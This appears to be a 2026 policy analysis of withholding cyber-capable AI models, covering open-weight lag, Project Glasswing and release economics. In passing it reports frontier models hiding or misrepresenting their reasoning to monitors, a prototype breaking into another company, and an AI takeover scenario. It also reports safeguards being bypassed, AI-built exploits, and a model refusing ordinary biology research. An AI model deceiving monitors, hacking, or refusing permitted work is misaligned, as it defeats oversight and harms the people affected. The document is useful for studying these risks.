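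A lag in months translates roughly into a difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February, the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model m months behind can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(m/4.7), which is about 1.8 for a 4-month lag and 2.8 for a 7-month lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, so a model that trailed them by the same number of months would be further behind in ability.

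#### Kimi K3

The next open-weight contender was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to come out. They found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
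|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks on which it gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used on Astra, gives credit for each stage of turning a known flaw into a working attack, up to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

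Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10. Whether Kimi K3 had caught up depends on whether an attacker needs to succeed reliably. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But against a real company, each failure might alert the defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

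### Why estimates of the lag differ

Other researchers have put the lag at anything from three months to ten.

| Estimate | Area | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 only | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 only | Overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
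| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | Overall | 4–6 |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | Overall | 8–10 |

Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding that a model has caught up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one index. Because the index is uncertain, its researchers recalculated it many times from random resamples of the scores. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This lenient rule gave an average lag of four months. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

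AISI and Epoch also measured the lag at different times. AISI compared release dates, so it measured the lag on the day each open model came out. The lag then grows by a month every month until a better open model appears. An open model that is 4 months behind at release is 7 months behind 3 months later if no better one has appeared, and its average lag over that period is 5.5 months. Epoch averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This would produce a longer lag than AISI's method if Epoch's rule for catching up were less lenient.

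The estimated lag depends most on the choice of benchmark. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, and its score then overstates its general ability. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months across nine public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months across eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

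Estimates disagree on whether open models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months in May, and its *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months in October. CAISI (2026) found a shorter lag in hacking for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from December overall. The estimates' different dates and methods may explain this disagreement as much as any difference between hacking and general capability does.

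All these studies compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Companies keep some of their best models private, and Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its figure may be too low. Anthropic's staff, for example, had apparently been using Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. The lag is longer by this private period when it is measured from the day the capability first exists. The hold also begins on that day, so the developer has more time than the public lag alone. If the public lag is 4 months and the company had the model for 1.4 months before anyone else could test it, the window is 5.4 months.

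Studies can measure only how long open models took to reach levels they have already reached. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, nobody knows how long open models will need to match it. When holding back a model with hacking abilities, it is sensible to plan for the low end of the range, about 4 months, because a developer loses little by finishing its safeguards early but loses most of the benefit of waiting if an open model catches up first.

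### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Closed rivals can catch up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A closed model of nearly the same ability was therefore on sale for 47 of the 63 days between that announcement and Anthropic's release of Fable 5.

AISI tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its six longest hacking tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Under the usual token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once the testers removed the limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's other network,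 which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results came from a newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested first. A developer can keep improving a model while holding it back, so the safeguards it is preparing may have to cover more than the ability that prompted the hold.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to developers through its ordinary service. AISI and CAISI test US closed models with safeguards switched off, but the public versions run with them on, so a criminal who bought access to GPT-5.5 did not get all the capability AISI had measured. In the formula above, r rose on 23 April but probably stayed well below 1. How far it rose depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards resisted determined attackers.

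OpenAI put a model close to Mythos Preview in capability on general sale the same month that Anthropic began its public hold. Either the cyber safeguards that OpenAI had been strengthening since February made a long hold unnecessary, or OpenAI accepted a risk that Anthropic did not. By late summer the two companies' policies had moved closer together. Both required organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

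### When an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview

Counting AISI's 4 to 7 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April gives a date between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a week into OpenAI's hold on Astra. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, so the weights came out around the end of August, 4.7 months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

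Z.ai reached the same capability quickly. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai announced the two versions, which share a base model, 59 days apart. The model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected, and its scores on tests of building exploits more than doubled. Rivals watching for a large new training run would have had no warning.

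Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Building exploits in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |

Z.ai published the first three comparisons, which appear in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In them, GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. The gap with Mythos Preview may be a little smaller, since Mythos 5 is possibly stronger. The last comparison, which Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*, is with Mythos Preview itself. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent, a difference that could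 easily be due to chance.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people regard open ones as dangerous, so its judgement needs independent support.

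The independent results are more mixed. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch reported is also for GLM-5.3. Counting back from the end of August puts GLM-5.3 at the level models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the lag is instead counted from mid-October, when Epoch published the figure, the comparison moves to March or April and could include Mythos Preview.

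On balance, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up at building exploits by the end of August, near the early end of the predicted range. It had probably not caught up at carrying a long attack through a whole network, so the lead over it had shrunk but not disappeared.

#### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

Z.ai published the model with safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These measures can protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who downloads the model can remove them as easily as a thief could remove them from a stolen copy.

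Attackers may need only simple techniques. Fasano and colleagues found that, in Anthropic's simulated tests, such techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. For a developer of open-weight models, a hold is the last chance to test and correct the safeguards. Z.ai's hold lasted two weeks.

According to Blanco, the critic Nathan Lambert thought the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This observation is useful, but it covers a short period, victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and some attacks take months to come to light. Attackers were also trying similar tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers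 at the security company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Epoch's researchers have also used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks.

#### Applying the timing condition

If Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, the window to the end of August was about 6 months. Anthropic's hold H lasted about 3.5 months, which left more than two months to spare. The hold had some value because Fable 5's safeguards were working before an unprotected alternative existed.

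A company that started from nothing in February would have done much worse. With the lead time of at least 12.5 months estimated for Anthropic's safeguards, and no head start,

H = 12.5 − 0 = 12.5 months, and W ≈ 6 months.

The safeguards would have been ready more than six months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Even if the finished model had halved the lead time, they would have been ready only just before or just after that release. For Mythos Preview, then, a hold could replace the last few months of preparation but not all of it.

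By the same count from Astra's release on 3 September, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would arrive between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because Astra was a large jump, but OpenAI held it back for about four weeks, far less than any plausible lag.

### Distillation

A defender of holds can argue that holding back a model delays rivals from matching it, because it prevents distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is usually much cheaper than developing the same skills independently, but rivals can't do it while the model is closed to the public.

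The threat is real enough that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier against it. Holding the model back is a more complete defence than a classifier, as long as the partners with restricted access don't let others use the model. They did not fully prevent this with Mythos, which some outsiders reached through a third-party environment.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. A developer that trains its model on output from the public versions of US models would get plenty of good code but few complete attacks, because the safeguards block them. Its model could then do well on ordinary programming but fail at the last stage of an exploit, as Kimi K3 did on all 41 tasks. The results are consistent with distillation, but they don't show that Moonshot copied anyone.

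Holding back a model may offer only limited protection, as GLM-5.3 shows. Hacking is one of the easier skills for a model to learn without distilling from another model, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works. A developer can therefore let its model attempt thousands of attacks and reward the successes. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, which can include both this practice and distillation, so the model card doesn't establish how much of the skill Z.ai developed independently.

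The dates suggest that open-weight developers may not have needed to wait for public access to begin catching up. If they had, the lag of 4 to 7 months would have run from Fable 5's release on 9 June, and an equivalent to Mythos Preview would have appeared between October 2026 and January 2027. GLM-5.3 came at least a month before that period. Z.ai may have developed the capability independently, or it may have had help from another closed model. For example, GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April, and Anthropic's hold could not keep anyone from copying it.

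## What a hold does for defenders and for everyone else outside

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders nearly five months before an open-weight model matched it at building exploits. In that time they could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software while few attackers had a model as capable. But they found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Most people outside the company had no access, and some critics think such delays make society less safe in the long run.

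### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Members could scan their own programs and open-source ones. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, so roughly three-quarters of the organisations joined when the public hold was almost over.

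Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, counts flaws in partners' software separately from those in open-source projects. After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which turned up 23,019 possible flaws of all severities. People had checked only some of the open-source findings that the model rated most serious.

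| Open-source findings, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of every severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real flaws of high or critical severity | 1,094 |

About 62 per cent of the checked findings were both real and serious. If the same share held for all 6,202 findings, the open-source code would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

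That may be too high. Garrity (2026), of the security firm VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the findings high or critical. The maintainers, the people who look after each project, put only 51.3 per cent in those categories. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide, although they had rated only a small part of the findings.

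The partners' 10,000 are harder to check, because Anthropic published neither the details nor the total number the partners had fixed. Figures are available for some individual companies. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws for one release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the company's improved methods for directing them, so access to Mythos Preview explains only part of the increase.

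### The shortage of repairs

Mozilla has paid staff who know Firefox's code, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and repairs in those projects fell far behind. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the open-source flaws it has reported. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures, which cover flaws found by all its Claude models.

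| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. The true backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Anthropic also sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, at some maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. But outside firms had confirmed up to about 4,100 findings that had not yet gone to a maintainer.

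The end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, is the important date for judging the hold. Garrity looked at the dashboard about five months into the project and found 421 patches. By then, maintainers had had at least 90 days to fix each of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches were for those early reports, only 26 per cent of the flaws would have been patched. Anthropic's separate public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

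The security expert Bruce Schneier noticed the same shortage in June. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results whose details it would not release. Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for the secrecy. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give people time to update. But the hold was short by that standard. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the project, would have had until 6 July to deal with it, almost four weeks after Fable 5's release.

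A model that is better at finding flaws does little to shorten this delay. When Anthropic has a flaw checked before reporting it, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write it up. When Anthropic sends a report unchecked, the maintainer has to work out whether the flaw is real. Serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor reports written by AI, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

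A patch to widely used software can protect far more people than those in the project's 200 or so organisations, as long as the makers and owners of the affected devices install it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers patched it.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

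Installing a patch often takes a while. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), companies often test patches first to make sure they don't crash anything, and many patches require taking a system offline. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet patched.

A security patch can also help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Until recently, few people had the expertise to do this. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. The Windows result is more worrying because it shows that keeping source code private, as Microsoft does with Windows, gives only limited protection.

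Researchers at Epoch AI then tested whether an attacker without access to a closed model could do the same. They focused on the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Firefox has this gap because Mozilla develops it in public. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but anyone can read the corrected code.

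In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated hacker with little money. They gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack in an offline environment. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A victim would only need to open a webpage for the attacker to read files on their computer. The researchers told the model that this was a security exercise, and no safeguards from Z.ai or any other provider stopped them.

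Several details of the study make the threat look somewhat smaller. Setting up and refining the experiment cost more than $100,000, although a second attacker could reuse such work. To attack the most recent versions, the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published fix. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, all of which failed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

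They advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

The study gives more reason to worry about the thousands of flaws Glasswing uncovered that still have no known patch. While Mythos Preview was closed to the public and open-weight models were weaker, few attackers could turn a fresh fix into an attack, so publishing a fix was less risky in May than in October. Maintainers will have to publish the remaining fixes in the more dangerous conditions. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders also gain something from the end of their head start, because any of them can now use GLM-5.3 to check their own systems.

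The hold gave defenders useful time, but they lacked the staff and procedures to use most of it. Before Mythos Preview existed, developers and software makers could have paid for more people to check reports, agreed with maintainers on how to handle large numbers of them, and shortened update schedules, since none of this required the finished model.

### The gap between internal and public models

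The members of Glasswing got the model early, while everyone else had to use something weaker. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on an AI Futures blog from about late June 2026, tentatively opposes holds that let development and internal use continue, because they make the company's own models stronger than anything the public can use. The main worry is that an AI, or a few people who control one, could take over.

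In the post's account, a company uses its best model internally to do AI research, and that model helps build a more capable one. Eventually one of these successors can take over once it is public. Checking that successor before release is too late, because an earlier model inside the company has already shaped its goals. The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goals are not what people wanted. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, although its descendants do not kill anyone until 2030.

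According to the post, delaying public release does nothing about this danger and causes other problems. It concentrates powerful abilities in a few hands and gives society less time to understand them and react. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work. If the public later receives the withheld abilities all at once, it will be less prepared than if it had received them gradually.

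#### Whether internal use fixes the danger in place

The first part of the argument is a forecast that depends on models that can do AI research almost entirely by themselves. The incidents during internal use in 2026 support it only partly, by showing that a model can do harm before release. None is known to involve a model deliberately shaping its successor. The forecast is still worth taking seriously because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement.

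The benefit of public release is less clear. The post warns that a sufficiently capable model might fake good behaviour during its developer's checks, and such a model could fool customers and outside researchers too. Public use also failed to reveal some of the faults of 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already public when they caused incidents during internal use, and customers' experience of Sol with its usual safeguards was a poor guide to how it would act without them.

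#### Whether the gap and the jump grow

A hold creates a gap between the company's newest model and the newest one the public can use, but that gap does not necessarily widen. Suppose a company finishes a better model every two months and releases each one after a four-month hold. The public still gets a new model every two months and is always two models behind. Each release is also no bigger a jump than it would have been without the hold.

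The gap grows if holds become longer or if the internal models speed up research, so that each month of delay contains more progress. The jump grows if the company skips releases. If it released nothing for eight months and then published its newest model, customers would receive four steps of progress at once. The post's warning therefore applies much more strongly to irregular or open-ended holds than to a short, regular one.

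Developments in 2026 partly fit the worrying pattern. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had no plans to offer its "Model 2" to anyone else. People who spoke to Mills said that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Two of their examples are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. But neither company regularly publishes a measure of the gap between its unreleased and public models, so outsiders can't tell how fast it is growing.

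#### Power and public understanding

Glasswing spread access beyond Anthropic, but many of its launch partners were already among the largest companies in the world. According to a footnote in the post, sharing a model with a few outside partners misses most of the benefits of public release. Competition probably limited Anthropic's advantage more than Glasswing did, since OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after the announcement. A hold would concentrate power much more if the company doing it were a year ahead of everyone else.

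Society can learn about a model without having access to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described what it could do, and reported in its May update that Glasswing had led many other organisations to check their own code with weaker models already on sale. Public testing by the UK AI Security Institute gave outsiders some independent evidence. By contrast, the public learned little about OpenAI's research prototype until after it had broken into another company. Some of the unpreparedness that the post attributes to delay comes from secrecy, which a company can reduce by publishing test results during a hold.

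People learn some things by using a model that they can't learn from test results. Schneier disputed the widespread belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. If Mythos had been public, Schneier and anyone else who doubted those claims could have tested them.

#### The post's concessions

The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It also allows that the best protection might be for a company never to release the most capable model available, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers, though it says this would take great discipline and a lot of money. It tentatively concludes that, overall, public release looks better on most people's values, except for someone concerned only with misuse over the next weeks or months.

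The public hold on Mythos Preview lasted nine weeks and the one on Astra lasted four, so both fit that exception. The author would still have released Mythos soon after training, judging the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level to be quite low. Events have not contradicted this judgment. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. But by then defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for months, so this does not prove that an unprotected release in April would have gone equally well. A cyberattack can also do enormous damage without being a global catastrophe, and Anthropic was trying to prevent such damage too.

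According to the post, attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology, but refusals are a better answer there because they hinder defenders less. Fable 5's launch casts some doubt on that, since its safeguards turned away most requests about biology, including ordinary research. Project Glasswing has no obvious counterpart in biology, where defenders can't send out a patch within weeks, so a hold there mainly gives developers time to improve the safeguards.

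According to the post, the biggest downside of public release may be that it speeds up other developers' AI research. Rivals can use a released model to automate their own research, or train on its answers. This brings dangerous models closer and shrinks the leading company's lead. But the post counts less concentrated power among the benefits of release, so a smaller lead is an argument both for and against it. The post doesn't estimate how the harm compares with the benefit. It suggests that developers could block the use of public models for advanced AI research, which would preserve some of the lead and some of the concentration of power.

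#### Slowing internal use as well

The post recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview did not meet this condition, because staff used the model heavily throughout. OpenAI came closer with Astra when it paused some training and internal work. The author also thinks delaying release might make companies more willing to delay internal use later, and asks people who support holds for that reason to be open about it.

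A footnote goes further for models nearly able to automate AI research, proposing that companies release them to the public before using them for that research. This is hard to apply to a model that is also dangerous in customers' hands. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity, so under this rule OpenAI would have needed working misuse safeguards before its own researchers could start using the model. Each month of delay in the safeguards would also delay the company's research, which would give a developer a strong reason to build them in advance.

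### Models that a company may never release

By late November, some people at the leading companies were considering a hold with no planned end. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. People at both companies and elsewhere were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

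The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. These claims are hard to check because the sources were anonymous and the models are closed to outsiders. But they are consistent with OpenAI's earlier admission that monitoring of reasoning was weaker for Astra.

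OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe, and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. The spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had been clear that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs ...". In their replies, neither company committed to keeping a model from the public permanently or to ending its internal use.

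An indefinite hold is a lasting decision about who may use a model, unlike the delay that Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic made strong enough safeguards the condition for releasing models like Mythos Preview, and it was working on those safeguards. The length of a hold, H = L − a, depends on the safeguard's lead time L. If nobody knows how to make a deceptive model trustworthy, nobody can estimate L, and the company can't know whether the hold will end in six months or never.

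The benefits of a permanent hold still run out. If open-weight models continue to trail by 4 to 7 months, the public will have an equivalent well within a year, unless other developers hold back too. The cumulative risk of theft also keeps growing, reaching 52 per cent after three years at the invented rate of 2 per cent a month. The company could delete the old weights once it had a better model, but it would then have to protect the better model's weights.

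Mills mentions a compromise in which companies would keep the models to themselves and offer products based on them for business, science and mathematics. The public could share in some of the gains, such as a new proof or drug design, without being able to direct the model that produced them, which would limit misuse and distillation. The companies would still decide which problems the models worked on and who received the results, so the compromise would do little about concentrated power.

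Keeping the model for internal use is an odd response to deception in particular. A classifier or an account check can make a dangerous but obedient model safer to sell. But if the model misleads its supervisors, the company's own researchers are exposed first, and they may give it access to code and training systems that no customer could. OpenAI was more consistent after the Hugging Face attack, when it closed its research prototype to its own researchers as well.

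## Commercial pressure to end a hold

A company that withholds a finished model loses the money it would have earned by selling access. Even if nobody steals the weights and no rival catches up, the usable window W ends when this loss exceeds what the company's managers and investors will accept.

### What each week costs

The most direct loss from a hold is the price difference between the new model and the old ones. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Until Fable 5 came out, customers outside Project Glasswing could buy only weaker Claude models.

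A company still has to pay its bills while it holds back a model. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is evidently counting on earning far more, and it owes the money whether or not it has a new model to sell. It also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

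Some customers won't wait for a held model and will build their software around a rival's instead. To switch back, they have to rewrite and retest part of that software, so a company can lose them for much longer than the hold lasts. GPT-5.5 was available to such customers for most of the public hold on Mythos Preview.

A held model also becomes outdated as competitors release new ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models about three weeks later, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A model that would have led the market in early September could easily have fallen behind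 by late November, and its developer would have had to charge less for it.

A rough calculation shows how the losses build up. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about R = $1.3 billion a week. It was 47 per cent higher than in the previous quarter, which is growth of about 3 per cent a week. Suppose, pessimistically, that all this growth comes from new models and that a hold stops it. A hold of n weeks then costs

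R × [(1.03 − 1) + (1.03² − 1) + … + (1.03ⁿ − 1)].

This comes to $0.4 billion for 4 weeks, $1.9 billion for 9 weeks and $18 billion for 26 weeks. Later weeks cost more because the missed growth compounds, with the fourth week costing about $0.16 billion and the twenty-sixth about $1.5 billion. Starting work on safeguards early shortens the hold by removing its last weeks, which are the most expensive.

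Anthropic's actual results show no loss on this scale. It kept Mythos-class models off general sale for most of the second quarter, and its revenue still grew by about 144 per cent from the first quarter. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after Fable 5's launch. Revenue might have grown even faster without the hold, and much else changed between the two quarters. But a fast-growing company with other good models to sell can evidently afford a nine-week hold.

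### What each company expects the other to do

A company's willingness to hold a model also depends on its rivals' plans. Suppose companies A and B each have a dangerous model, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold it or release it before its safeguards are ready. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and combine profit with whatever value each company places on avoiding harm.

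| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both hold. If A expects B to hold, A prefers to hold as well, because 4 is more than 3. If A expects B to release, A prefers to release and get 2, since by holding it would lose customers without preventing much of the harm. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. A's average payoff is 4p if it holds and 3p + 2(1 − p) if it releases, so A holds only if

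4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

A company that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would therefore release, although both would be better off holding.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the name of a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma. The example would become one if the payoff for releasing alone were 5 instead of 3, because A would then release even if it were certain that B would hold. Good evidence about each other's plans can be enough to keep both companies holding in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining a company that releases too early. In a petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies blamed "intense competitive pressure" for making it impossible to slow down alone, which is consistent with either game.

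Small changes to the payoffs can make A much more willing to hold.

| Change to the example | A's new payoffs | A holds if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% |
| A has a large lead | 3 instead of 0 for holding while B releases | 0% (A always holds) |
| More of the harm falls on the releaser | 1 less for releasing, whatever B does | 33% |
| Restricted release earns revenue | 1 more for holding, whatever B does | 33% |

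If A has a large lead, it loses few customers to B's weaker model and can still sell to those customers later. But leads can be short, as Anthropic found when OpenAI started selling GPT-5.5.

A developer has more commercial reason to withhold a model that deceives its users than one that is good at hacking. Deceived users can complain, sue or leave, so the developer pays for some of the damage. If a criminal uses a model to hack a hospital, the hospital pays, unless a court or government makes the developer share the cost.

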